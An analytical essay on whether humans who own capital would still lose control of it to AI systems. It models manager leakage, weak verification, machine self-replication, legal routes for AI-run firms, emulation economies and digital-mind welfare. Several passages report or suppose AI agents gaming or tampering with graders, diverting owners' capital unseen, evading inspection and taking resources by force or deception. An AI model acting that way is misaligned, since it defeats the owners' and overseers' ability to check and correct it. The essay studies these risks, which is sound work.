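Capital is self-directed when machines decide how to use it without human supervision, whoever legally owns it. For example, a family whose fortune is managed by a machine trustee still owns its wealth but no longer controls it. With a trust, somebody chose to give up control. Ordinary owners could lose it gradually by hiring machine managers, letting them reinvest the profits, and checking their work a little less each year.

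*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* gives five reasons to expect people to become disempowered, even in a peaceful economy where they start with all the capital. New kinds of capital would overtake the kinds that people own. Nobody could buy a piece of every new firm. Machines would keep some of the gains from any deal with human owners. Even small losses would compound as the economy grew. Managers would have more real power over firms than shareholders. These arguments are informal and rest mainly on a comparison with landed aristocrats, so it helps to quantify them.

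### Owners who cannot check their managers

Conflict between owners and managers is much older than AI. A manager knows the business, while a typical shareholder owns small pieces of many firms and has little reason to study any of them closely. According to the essay, owners can usually prevent only the worst abuses, and the problem will get worse when managers think faster than shareholders, coordinate better with each other and work in industries that no human understands. People might then lose practical control long before their recorded ownership falls.

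Financial results alone would tell owners very little. Suppose a manager diverts 1% of a company's value each year into projects the owners would reject, and the company's yearly return also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If d is the yearly shortfall and σ the standard deviation, the shortfall reaches two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance, after

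(2σ/d)²

years. That comes to 900 years. Comparing the company with similar firms might reduce the unexplained variation to 3 points, but owners would still need 36 years of results. If all the similar firms had the same kind of manager, the comparison would reveal nothing.

Owners would have to look at what managers do, and there would be far too much to check. Christiano imagines 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. If all 7 billion people spent eight hours a day on this, each machine worker would get 29 seconds of attention a day in the first case and 3 seconds in the second. Christiano expects the machines that people leave alone to outnumber and outperform the ones they manage closely.

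If he is right about performance, owners have a reason not to supervise. Suppose an owner loses 1% of her wealth a year to leakage, but approving every decision would reduce her growth by two percentage points. She ends up richer if she doesn't supervise. Each owner might reasonably make this choice, and the human share would still shrink.

Machines could do most of the checking on machine managers, much as auditors do for shareholders today. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that a checker built the same way as the manager will tend to miss the same errors, so cheap machine audits could create false confidence. A different kind of machine should make a better checker, though probably not if both learned from the same data.

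In some tests, current AI systems already try to game the grading. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This was a capabilities test, not a business, but a manager whose pay or survival depended on an audit would face a similar temptation.

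### New industries and new firms

People can also lose their share of wealth when it grows in assets they don't own. The essay points out that the Industrial Revolution created most of its capital from scratch, in factories, canals and railways, and that people who started with little often came to own it. After full automation, the new capital might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet.

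Humans who own a little of everything through an index fund could still lose share, because index funds buy established firms, and in a period of rapid change much of the growth happens in firms too new to be in the index. Suppose old firms start with 99% of all wealth and grow at 5% a year, while new firms start with 1% and grow at 25%. The new firms catch up after about 26 years. If humans own all the old firms, their share of wealth at that point is 50% if they own none of the new firms and 75% if they own half of them.

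Whether existing owners of capital can get a stake in new firms depends on how much those firms need their money. The essay's examples are internet companies and early factories, which often started small and grew by reinvesting profits. An economy of robots, chip factories and solar fields would probably need much more capital at the start. Humans would own nearly all of that capital and could demand shares in return.

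Even if humans supply all the capital, they might not get its full value. Suppose machine-run firms have projects worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly. A lender who knew each project's value could charge that amount, but one who doesn't must set a single price, and the most profitable is $50. The half of firms with projects worth more than that borrow, and together they keep a third of the value their projects create. The essay argues that independent machines would build their first fortunes from gains like these, because they would understand new industries better than their human lenders.

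This argument is weaker than it looks because machine founders would be easy to copy. By the essay's own account, industrialists got good terms partly because few people had their skills, while many landowners had sites to rent. If a thousand equally good machine founders wanted the same loan, they would bid against each other until the lender got nearly all of the gain. A firm with secret technology could negotiate better terms, but its profits would go to its shareholders. If they were human, the firm would take nothing from humans as a whole unless its managers also escaped the shareholders' control.

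### How fast leakage dilutes the owners

The essay's most sweeping claim is that owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the value it creates. If 1% goes to newcomers in every round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, and it shrinks sooner when growth is faster because the rounds come more often.

Under the share equation, this claim holds when human and machine wealth grow at the same rate apart from leakage. A leakage of 1% a year then halves the human share in about 69 years and cuts it to a tenth in 230. But the claim fails if human wealth grows faster than machine wealth by more than the leakage rate. If it grows four percentage points faster, the human share settles at 1 − 0.01/0.04, or 75%. Human wealth would have to keep growing faster indefinitely, which seems unlikely unless machine-controlled funds spend heavily on their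 goals.

Wealth can also come back. A machine-run firm may fail and leave its assets to human creditors, or shareholders may discover what a manager is doing and replace it. Suppose a fraction μ of machine-controlled wealth returns to human control each year and both sides otherwise grow equally. The human share then settles at

μ/(λ + μ).

If 1% leaks out and 3% comes back, the share humans keep is again 75%. So a society that is bad at preventing leakage could still keep most of its wealth if it is good at recovering what leaks.

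It also matters a great deal what the 1% is a percentage of. The calculations above take it as 1% of all human wealth each year. The essay's wording fits 1% of newly created value at least as well, and that is a much smaller loss. If a fraction ℓ of the growth in human wealth leaks to machines, and both sides earn and spend at the same rates, then

h = G^(−ℓ),

where G is the number of times total wealth has multiplied since humans owned everything. At ℓ = 1%, the economy would have to double 100 times before the human share fell to half.

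| Growth in total wealth | 1% of new wealth leaks | 10% leaks | 50% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 95% | 63% | 10% |
| 9,600-fold | 91% | 40% | 1% |
| 21 trillion-fold | 74% | 5% | under a millionth |

The second and third rows show how much energy use would have to grow for the economy to use all the sunlight reaching the Earth and the whole output of the Sun, respectively. If wealth grew in proportion to energy use, humans who lost 1% of new wealth would still hold nearly three quarters of all wealth by the time machines had surrounded the Sun with collectors. If they lost 10% or more, the effect would be serious well before then.

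The essay guesses that established owners capture less than half of new value today, which would put an economy like ours in the last column. But most of the rest now goes to other people, such as founders and workers. That value counts as leakage only if machines end up deciding how to use it, and no one has measured how often that would happen.

### Managers who share their owners' aims

All of this assumes that machine managers have different aims from their owners. If people could build managers that reliably shared their aims, they would lose nothing by leaving them unsupervised. Humans with 90% of the capital would also have 90% of the machine talent working for them, so they would spot new industries as early as anyone and bargain with independent machines on equal terms. The wealth would still count towards the human share, provided the owners could understand what their managers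 were doing and give them new instructions.

This is the best reply to the five arguments because it addresses the ignorance that most of them rely on. An aristocrat couldn't hire an industrialist who cared only about the aristocrat's family. The essay also argues that there is little commercial reason to build machines with independent long-term goals when obedient ones would be more useful. It predicts that such machines will come from accidents, hostile people, or competition that gradually rewards more autonomy.

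The reply works only if faithful managers are about as good at business as the others. If they earned one percentage point a year less, the human share would fall from 90% to 50% in 220 years, even without any leakage. They also have to stay faithful as engineers copy and update them. If each year 1% of human-owned capital came under a manager whose aims had drifted, and nobody noticed, the result would be the same 1% leak as before.

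Some owners might not try very hard to prevent machines from running their capital unsupervised. Christiano thinks most people don't much care whether the agents that hold resources share their long-term values. A pensioner whose fund pays her on time has little reason to ask what the fund will do with its capital in 200 years.

### Formal models of the loss of control

Economists have begun to model parts of this process mathematically. Growiec and colleagues describe how machines could come to have capital of their own. At first, human-owned companies collect the income from AI services. Later, managers under pressure to raise profits or win market share let the machines decide how to use it, or the machines take control by force. The machines then buy physical capital, which starts the dual economy of humans and machines.

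Their production function suggests why the machines' share of that capital would then tend to one. It treats physical capital and thinking as complements, and the human sector has only human minds, so adding machinery soon stops being useful there. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights on the two inputs, a human sector that starts with equal amounts of both can at most double its output by adding machinery. The machine sector can keep adding both minds and machinery, so it outgrows the human one.

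The weak point is that people would have to keep their capital in the slow sector. If they rented robots and computers to the machine sector instead, they would earn the same return as the machines, and their share of resources would depend on how well they could control capital that machines ran.

Catalini and colleagues model what happens when people can't check the work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls with computing power, but the cost of verifying it depends on scarce human experience and on how long mistakes take to show up. Firms therefore deploy agents whose work nobody verifies, because they keep the savings and others bear much of the risk. The amount of misdirected work is

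X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L,

where L is the amount of work agents do, v is the fraction that people can verify, and τ measures how closely agents follow human intent, from zero to one. If people can verify 20% of the work and τ is 0.9, then 8% of it is misdirected. If v falls to 5% and τ to 0.7, the figure rises to 28.5%.

Catalini and colleagues expect pressure on both numbers. Automating junior jobs removes the training that produces experienced checkers, and the remaining experts teach the machines each time they correct them. Alignment also drifts as the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can check. Better training for people, or more investment in verification, could offset these effects.

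The misdirected work uses up resources, so capital grows by

output − human consumption − X − depreciation.

In the worst case, measured output rises sharply while the capital stock shrinks. One example is a machine-run hedge fund that reports steady profits while building up hidden risks that eventually ruin it.

As a model of lost ownership, this leaves out the most important step, because X disappears from the economy without any machine acquiring it. In the share equation, such waste would lower the growth of human wealth, a, and would lower the growth of machine wealth, b, equally if machine-controlled firms made similar mistakes. It becomes leakage only if agents keep control of what they divert, for example by using a company's computers to run a venture that its owners don't know about. The equation containing X also subtracts agent work from output as if both had the same units,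 so it can't be used to estimate the size of the loss without further assumptions.

Machines that copy themselves could take over resources even without any intent to do so. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. Prices can't direct resources away from the mutants because buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly.

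Lo and Zhao reach a less bleak result with a model in which machines may need people's help to recover from failures. Each AI system can spend a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, or put everything into copying itself. Serving people slows its growth in normal times. But each training cycle carries a probability p of a shared failure, such as a fault in software that all its relatives use, and people can then choose to restore the systems that have served them. The families of systems that grow fastest in the long run serve people part of the time, as insurance against such failures.

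If people can always tell which systems have served them, and help in no other way, the fraction of activity that serves people is

f = p/c − (1 − p)k,

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The number k is the machines' own ability to recover from a failure, divided by the ability people give them. With a 5% chance of failure and a service that costs 10% of resources, f is 50% when machines can't recover alone. It falls to zero when k reaches about 0.53, so service to people stops while human help is still worth nearly twice what machines can do for themselves.

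Growth in the machine population can push k past this point without any change in technology. Lo and Zhao assume that people can restore only a limited number of systems, so each time the number of machines doubles, the help available to each one halves and k doubles. If k starts at 0.01, it passes 0.53 after six doublings. Lo and Zhao prove that service to people eventually stops for good when machines can keep multiplying without human help. When machines can't, failures keep cutting the machine population back, and the service may return.

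People might also stop working out which systems deserve help. Lo and Zhao find that people who check can end up worse off than those who don't, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits. Harsh penalties for bad behaviour don't solve the problem when inspectors make mistakes, because such penalties can favour systems that are good at looking obedient or escaping control.

The dilution result depends heavily on the fixed limit on human help. If people used some of their machines to restore others, and this capacity grew as fast as the machine population, k would stay constant. The model also leaves out property, since it tracks how often machines serve people rather than how much wealth people control. Its restorers are more like customers who choose whom to help than owners who can sell a machine or replace its software. Its main lesson for ownership is that control based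 on machines needing human help can fade as machines multiply, even if nobody decides to end it.

### What the law lets machines own

Machines generally can't own property in their own names today. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the legal identity and registration that give people and firms access to courts and contracts. But a machine that controlled a company would have most of the practical powers of an owner, because a company can own land, hire staff and sue.

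Company law is only a weak barrier to machines running firms without people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, requires directors to be natural persons. A machine therefore can't sit on the board, but a human director could still approve whatever it recommends, despite having a legal duty to take care over decisions. Growiec and colleagues likewise suggest that machines could act through human "puppets".

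The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American laws, a person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow the decisions of a piece of software, and then resign as its only member. Other lawyers doubt this would work, because many states dissolve a company that has no members for long. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, but such laws don't by themselves stop a human-owned company from letting software run it.

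Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could use it to sign contracts, spend money and delegate limited powers to other systems. The purpose is accountability, since courts could trace each action to a human owner and could also punish the A-corp itself by taking away its money and computing power.

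A-corps, companies that humans own and AIs manage, might make accidents easier to trace but self-directed capital more common. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to go bankrupt and the survivors to have coherent goals, generally those of their senior AI managers. A human would own all the shares of such a company, but its assets would count towards humans' share of resources only if she could still decide how the company used them.

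Hadfield and Koh discuss making AI agents legal persons, which they present as an option and not as existing law. A European Parliament resolution suggested a status of "electronic persons" in 2017. An agent that was a legal person would need assets of its own, because a court can't collect damages from a defendant that has nothing. Legal personhood would let machines accumulate wealth openly, with no human owner whose stake would be diluted. Arbel and colleagues would avoid this by requiring human owners.

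### Experiments with machine-run businesses

A few companies have let AI agents run real shops. In *Project Vend*, published in 2025, the AI developer Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The store didn't make money. For a second phase, Anthropic gave the AI shopkeeper better tools, including one for collecting payment before it ordered goods. The shopkeeper also had to report to an AI boss called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week.

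Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which received a budget of $100,000. The shop had lost around $13,000 by the time of the article, and Luna estimated that the shop needed to make about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. Similar agents can turn a profit in simulations but have more trouble with real customers. An earlier agent, which ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish.

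Another agent, Mona, ran a café, which tested a wider range of tasks. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona read the lease, listed the permits and deadlines, advertised jobs within days, and negotiated with suppliers. Fortune (2026) reports that in these businesses a lead agent acts as chief executive, while others handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. The lead agent interviewed barista applicants by phone and made the job offers itself, but people still did the physical work.

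The agents' independence has clear limits. Although Andon Labs says that no human makes the decisions, it chose the business, provided the money and committed itself to Luna's three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The rent alone comes to $270,000 over the term, nearly three times Luna's budget, so unless the shop starts to earn money, it can stay open only as long as its human backers keep funding it. The agents control some capital for now, but humans can take it back whenever they like.

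Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, studied what AI agents do with their own resources by putting six agents, based on GPT or DeepSeek models, in each of 24 simulated worlds that could last up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day and 0.08 for each call to its model, and dropped out at zero. The only new energy came from a daily set of three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could talk, vote, and give or lend energy to each other, but nobody told them to trade.

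In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, the agents made 86 transfers, worth about 14% of the 944 units they earned, though two of those worlds had none. Many transfers kept another agent running. In a separate world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages but transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy had no consequences. The agents in those four worlds made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matched worlds where energy mattered, but they still competed for access to the puzzles.

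Giving a leader control over work also seemed to increase inequality. In half of the main worlds, the agents elected a leader who assigned the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had no power and a computer assigned the puzzles at random. A combined measure of inequality in work and energy, on a scale from zero to one, was 0.085 higher when the leader had real authority. With six worlds in each group, this evidence is suggestive but not strong. Worlds where leaders had real authority also had fewer days on which nobody received any work.

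These agents could trade and support each other, but energy earned no return, so the experiment couldn't test whether any agent would save, reinvest or compound a small advantage. Most agents struggled to survive. Across the 12 main worlds, they solved 62 of a possible 900 puzzles and remained in the experiment for less than half of their combined possible days.

The shops are not much better evidence about the next century. A manager that diverted 1% of a $100,000 business each year would take about $83 a month, which nobody could distinguish from a shop's losses on excess stock. The owners would also be watching the shop closely because it was an experiment, and the manager had no earlier profits to reinvest. The most important leakage would start after a machine had run a profitable firm well for 20 years and people had stopped checking.

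## Economies of digital minds

The AI agents that ran shops for Andon Labs had no wages or savings of their own, but a digital mind might. A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, and it could be an AI system or a working copy of somebody's brain. It might also want things for itself, own property and pay for hardware to run more copies of itself.

In the share equation, the earnings that digital minds save add to machine-controlled wealth, even if human owners keep control of everything they own. Suppose human and machine wealth otherwise grow at the same rate, but digital minds save wages worth 2% of all wealth each year. The human share then falls from 90% to 50% in about 29 years. If competition instead pushes their wages down to the cost of their hardware and energy, they have nothing to save and the human share stays at 90%.

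### Hanson's emulations

Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* sets out the most detailed scenario for an economy of digital minds. Its workers are emulations, or "ems". Engineers would make an em by scanning a human brain in fine detail and combining the scan with models of how each type of brain cell behaves. The resulting program would respond as the original person would. Hanson expects ems to displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap, perhaps within a century. The world economy might then double every few weeks.

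In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) argues that emulated minds, or ems, would bring fast economic growth and low wages. A shortage of workers holds back growth today, but a firm that could train one em and run a million copies would no longer face that shortage. Hanson infers both results from the assumptions that emulation works, markets are competitive and governments regulate little. He calls the fall in wages very robust.

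Rare skills wouldn't protect an em's pay for long, because firms could copy the skilled em too. Hanson also expects some ems to let anyone copy them and do any job for the cost of the hardware. Other workers could then charge more only if they were better than these copies.

Hardware and energy limit the population. Firms keep adding copies until the next one would earn only its upkeep. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, an em that can no longer earn its upkeep faces deletion unless its investments can pay to run it very slowly. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so retirement at a thousandth of normal speed would be very cheap.

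For the economy to double in weeks, factories would have to build computers vastly faster than they do now. Epoch AI observes that the world's computing power currently doubles every few years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports a historical argument for such a jump in *Superintelligence* (2014). By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. The first transition made growth about 246 times faster and the second about 144 times. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days. But two past transitions are a very small sample, and they don't show what would cause a third.

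Humans in this scenario live on what they owned at the start, such as shares and real estate. Hanson says that if the economy doubles every week, so does an investment portfolio, and a small fortune soon becomes a large one. Econlib quotes him as expecting the few future humans who aren't robots to keep a high standard of living, while most creatures descended from us live near subsistence. Caplan explains that humans will own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while the robots will own little besides their labour.

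The talk gives no path for the human share over time, but part of it can be calculated. Suppose the economy doubles every month, a woman's portfolio grows at the same rate, prices don't change, and she spends $50,000 a year. If she starts with $100,000, she keeps 94% of the wealth she would have had by spending nothing, so living costs hardly reduce her share. If she starts with $10,000, she keeps 40% and still becomes a millionaire within the year. If she starts with $5,000, she runs out of money in about eleven weeks.

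Human owners as a group would therefore lose little of their share if they spent only enough to feed and house themselves. They could lose much more if their spending rose with their wealth. Energy limits would also end such returns within a few years.

Hanson expects large fortunes to last longer in an em economy than they do now, because ems, like firms and cities, can last indefinitely and need not leave their fortunes to heirs. In 2012 the richest person in the world owned about 0.02% of the world's wealth. Hanson projects that the richest person in an em economy would own 3%. He bases this projection on what he calls "simple stats" about how unequal in size long-lived things such as firms and cities tend to be. If the projection is roughly right, a few ems would have savings to compound even if most earned only their upkeep.

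### Whether emulations would respect property

In this scenario, humans keep what they have only if the ems leave it with them. Hanson compares humans to today's retirees, whom workers could kill and rob but don't, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. Ems would also use contracts and courts, and those hoping to retire at slow speed would need their own investments to be safe.

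That gives ems a motive to protect property in general, but a weaker one to protect human property. Workers today have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Ems would never become biological humans, and most humans would have no em relatives, since Hanson thinks that copies of only a few hundred people might make up most of the em population. Governments have often seized the property of one unpopular group while protecting everyone else's.

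Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that ems would far outnumber humans, who would have most of the wealth but contribute nothing to production. Because fast ems would live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would become a large one over a human generation. If ems ran a thousand times faster than people, a 0.1% risk per em generation would add up to 63% over one human generation.

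This multiplication assumes that each generation faces the same risk, independently of the others. A property system that had survived 500 generations might be safer than a new one. Hanson also expects the ems who deal with humans to run at human speed, so they might share more of their lives with humans than Caplan supposes. But nobody can derive the risk from economics, and Hanson himself says he can't rule out a war.

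Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that those who own most of the wealth are in charge, so it would be odd to say that ems ruled a world that humans owned. That is true only as long as the ems keep accepting the humans' property rights.

### Bostrom's multipolar scenarios

In the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers "multipolar" futures, in which no single AI system or government dominates the rest. He compares human workers with horses, whose numbers in the United States collapsed after cars and tractors spread. Demand for human workers could likewise collapse, and wages could fall below what people need to live. Capital would then receive all the income, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's guide to the chapter.

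Unlike horses, humans own capital. Total income from capital would soar as machines became more productive and economic activity spread into space. If humans remained the owners, they could be very rich without wages. But Bostrom assumes human ownership and does not show that it will last.

Population growth threatens the gains. Malthus argued in 1798 that human numbers tend to rise until most people can barely support themselves. Rich countries have escaped this for two centuries because output grew faster than population and families chose to have fewer children. Digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could build computers for them. If their number doubled every week, then after 20 weeks a million-fold rise in total income would leave each mind with no more than before. The resources each mind needs to keep running would again limit their population.

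Slow human population growth could eventually have the same effect. In an economy that spreads through space in every direction, resources grow with the cube of time, so they multiply 1,331-fold between year 100 and year 1,100. A human population growing at 1% a year, a rate most people alive today would regard as modest, would multiply about 21,000-fold over the same period. Each person would then have about a sixteenth of what a person had in year 100.

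Growth in the number of digital minds does not by itself reduce the human share of wealth. If a billion new minds arrive without property, average income drops but nobody's holdings change. Human owners would lose share if they spent their wealth creating these minds, if the minds saved part of their pay, or if a government taxed the owners to support them. Bostrom's argument is strong on income per mind, but it needs one of these steps to support any conclusion about ownership.

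### Korinek's two populations

In a separate set of slides, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) drops the usual assumption that only humans count as economic agents and treats humans and machines as two populations that supply labour and absorb resources. Humans absorb food and machines absorb electricity, and either population grows if its members get more than they need to maintain themselves. This approach doesn't require machines to be conscious.

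In his simplest version, output is

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1 − α),

where T is a fixed resource such as land, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. A human needs s_h units of output a year and a machine needs s_m.

Suppose α is one quarter, T is one, and there is one unit of humans, who produce one unit of output and need all of it to live. Machines are exactly as productive but need only 0.1. If humans own the land and their number stays the same, machines multiply until an extra one adds only 0.1 to output. There are then about 3,160 machines per human, and output is 422 times as high. Each machine earns only its upkeep, while humans collect all the rent, so each human has about 106 times as much as before.

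If machines own the land, they can also live on the rent, so they multiply to about 10,000. A human then earns 0.075, or 7.5% of what she needs to survive. The two cases use the same technology and differ only in who owns the land.

Korinek notes that the first case could describe machines owned by humans or free machines that have nothing except their labour. In both, humans own all the land and machine upkeep absorbs three quarters of output, so machines can use most of what an economy produces without controlling any of its wealth.

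His main result, which he calls an "Iron Law", is that as machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the property. The second is that machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what humans consume. The third is that human labour is essential for something machines can't do without. The second condition is hard to meet if humans and machines both need sunlight and land, and full automation rules out the third.

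The first condition seems stricter than necessary. In the numerical example, humans who kept half the land and never sold it would still have about 84 times what they started with, however high the machines' demand for the rest. If machine upkeep fell further, the rent would rise. So humans do badly in this simple version only if they lose the land, and the law seems to assume that they do.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) lists ways machines could come to hold resources. They might start with some property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient. They might also get resources outside the property system, by force or by outwitting people. Korinek cites computer viruses as an existing example. These are possibilities, not results of his model, which describes the combinations of humans and machines an economy could support but doesn't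 predict which one it will reach.

He is nonetheless fairly pessimistic. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his view that superintelligent machines, or humans enhanced with the same technology, will eventually take a growing share of scarce resources and push most people below subsistence. He sees large technology companies as early examples because they spend heavily to maintain and improve themselves and their shareholders have little control.

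Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, uses American national accounts to try to estimate how much of the economy's output humans and machines each absorb. He counts household consumption, which was 68% of spending in 2018, as absorption by humans, and investment, which was 18%, as absorption by machines. He thinks the mach share is really much higher, because firms record most of their spending on AI systems as running costs.

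These figures are a weak guide to the human share. Investment includes new houses and factories that people own and control, and a family that saves for its children also chooses investment over consumption. A rise in the machine figure would be worrying only if humans no longer decided what the investment was for.

### Dividing income by head or by ownership

With the same number of digital minds, humans can end up with nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on how the economy divides its income. Suppose there are 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, or a thousand minds per human. Suppose also that humans own 90% of all wealth and that the minds' wages just cover their upkeep. The table shows the human share of the income left after upkeep.

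| How income is divided | 8 trillion minds | 8 quadrillion minds |
|---|---|---|
| Equally per mind | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| By ownership | 90% | 90% |
| 30% equally, the rest by ownership | 63% | 63% |

*Life after work* defends the hopeful version, though its publisher, Mechanize, is a company that wants to automate work and so has a commercial interest in the answer. *Life after work* compares humanity after automation to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month. The comparison shows that a small group of owners can live well among a much larger group of workers. But Qatar's government can send migrants home, and much of its income comes from gas. If digital minds ran the power grid, humans might be unable to remove them and might have no similar source of income.

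Dividing income equally could dispossess humans without anyone intending it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a basic income for people who have lost their jobs to AI. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it and can multiply quickly, an equal payment must eventually fall below what a human needs. For example, $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual income today, divided among about 8 trillion minds would give each about $12.50 a year. Paying according to need wouldn't help humans either, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

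Even a partial payment would reduce the human share of wealth over time. Suppose the 30% in the table is a tax on income from wealth, wealth returns 10% a year, and everyone saves what they receive. Nearly all the tax goes to digital minds, so humans transfer about 3% of their wealth to them each year. The human share falls from 90% to 50% in about 20 years.

The meaning of "per mind" is also unclear. Hanson imagines an emulated plumber who starts each day by making a thousand copies of himself. Each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one end. A government could count him as one claimant or as a thousand. If slow minds cost proportionally less, an owner could also replace one fast mind with a thousand slow ones for the same money and collect a thousand payments. Any rule that pays per mind would need to limit copying, or at least define what counts as one mind.

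### Whether a smaller human share would be a loss

Some people doubt that humans' share of resources and influence is worth protecting. One reader of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* accepted nearly all of the essay's argument but replied that peaceful disempowerment isn't necessarily bad. The prospect is painful to someone with a strong loyalty to the human species, but a more cosmopolitan view could treat AI systems as rightful heirs, like each new human generation.

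Brain emulations have the best claim to be humanity's heirs, because they would remember human lives and have human personalities. If a billionaire hands her fortune to her own emulation, the human share falls by definition, though both of them might say that nothing important has changed. The claim is weaker if a few hundred people supply nearly all the copies, since most other people would have no emulated successors. AI systems that weren't copied from a brain could be heirs only in a sense other than descent, presumably by sharing or respecting what people care about.

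Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being out of the same resources than humans can. Their reasons include faster thought and needing fewer resources to stay alive. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Evolution made human pain more intense than human pleasure because an injury can destroy an animal's chances of reproducing within seconds, while no single meal can improve them by as much. Engineers could design minds without that imbalance.

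Shulman and Bostrom argue that cheap, fast, happy digital minds could add up to large totals of well-being. They acknowledge that they are assuming such minds could be conscious, but point out that some theories of moral status don't require consciousness. They also try to show that their conclusion holds under many theories of what makes a life go well, including those based on achievement or satisfied preferences.

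*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the paper mixes claims about individuals with claims about numbers. The paper defines a super-beneficiary as an individual who gains more from resources than any human could, but its first reason for thinking digital minds could be super-beneficiaries is that there could be very many of them. The difference matters to anyone who thinks one person's survival should outweigh small benefits to any number of others. On that view, a trillion minds with modest claims would not automatically outweigh a human's claim to her home, but a single mind with an enormous need might.

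How much humans should give up also depends on the moral theory. A simple utilitarian would transfer everything to the super-beneficiaries. Many others think people may keep what they own, or at least that nobody may take it from them. To find a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom compare three allocations: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. The third is 99.99% as good as possible for the utilitarian. They suggest it might also be over 90% as good as possible for ordinary humans, because total resources would be much larger than today's.

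The second figure is an assumption that depends on the economy being very large. If wealth grew in proportion to energy use, an economy that used all the sunlight reaching the Earth would be about 9,600 times as large as today's, and humans with 0.01% of it would have slightly less than they have now. If the economy used the Sun's whole output, 0.01% would be about two billion times present wealth. The figure also depends on people mostly wanting to live well. Someone who wants humans to decide what happens to the galaxy would find 0.01% almost as bad as nothing.

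A harder objection to giving up resources is that the machines that end up with them might not be super-beneficiaries. Korinek's slides use Bostrom's example of a paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine could be patient, law-abiding and very rich. Market selection favours minds that earn and save, whether or not they enjoy anything or have values a human would recognise. Bostrom worries about an economy full of technological marvels with nobody conscious to benefit from them.

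This reply also relies partly on assumption, since no one knows what such machines would value. Suppose resources do 100 times as much good when they support happy digital minds as when they support humans, and no good when they support unconscious ones. If a tenth of machine wealth supported happy minds and the rest supported unconscious ones, machine wealth would still do ten times as much good on average as human wealth. But if another tenth supported minds as miserable as the first were happy, the average would be zero. So people who agree about ethics could disagree about whether a smaller human share would be a loss if they expect different kinds of machines.

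Whether the minds already exist may also matter. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override human ones. Someone who thinks morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people could agree, and see no loss in a future without super-beneficiaries. But once such minds exist, that argument gives no reason to ignore them.

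## From owning resources to influencing policy

Someone who would accept a smaller human share of wealth might still want people to control governments, which decide who can own property, who pays tax and who can vote. Political influence here means how much a government's decisions depend on what humans want. It could fall faster or more slowly than the human share of wealth, because people have influence as workers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers as well as owners.

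### What full automation does to each source of influence

Where wages make up 60% of income, a general strike stops most production, so governments and employers have a reason to bargain with workers. After full automation, machines would continue production during a strike. Even in Restrepo's model, where people still earn good wages, the economy eventually reaches a point where a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by only a tiny fraction.

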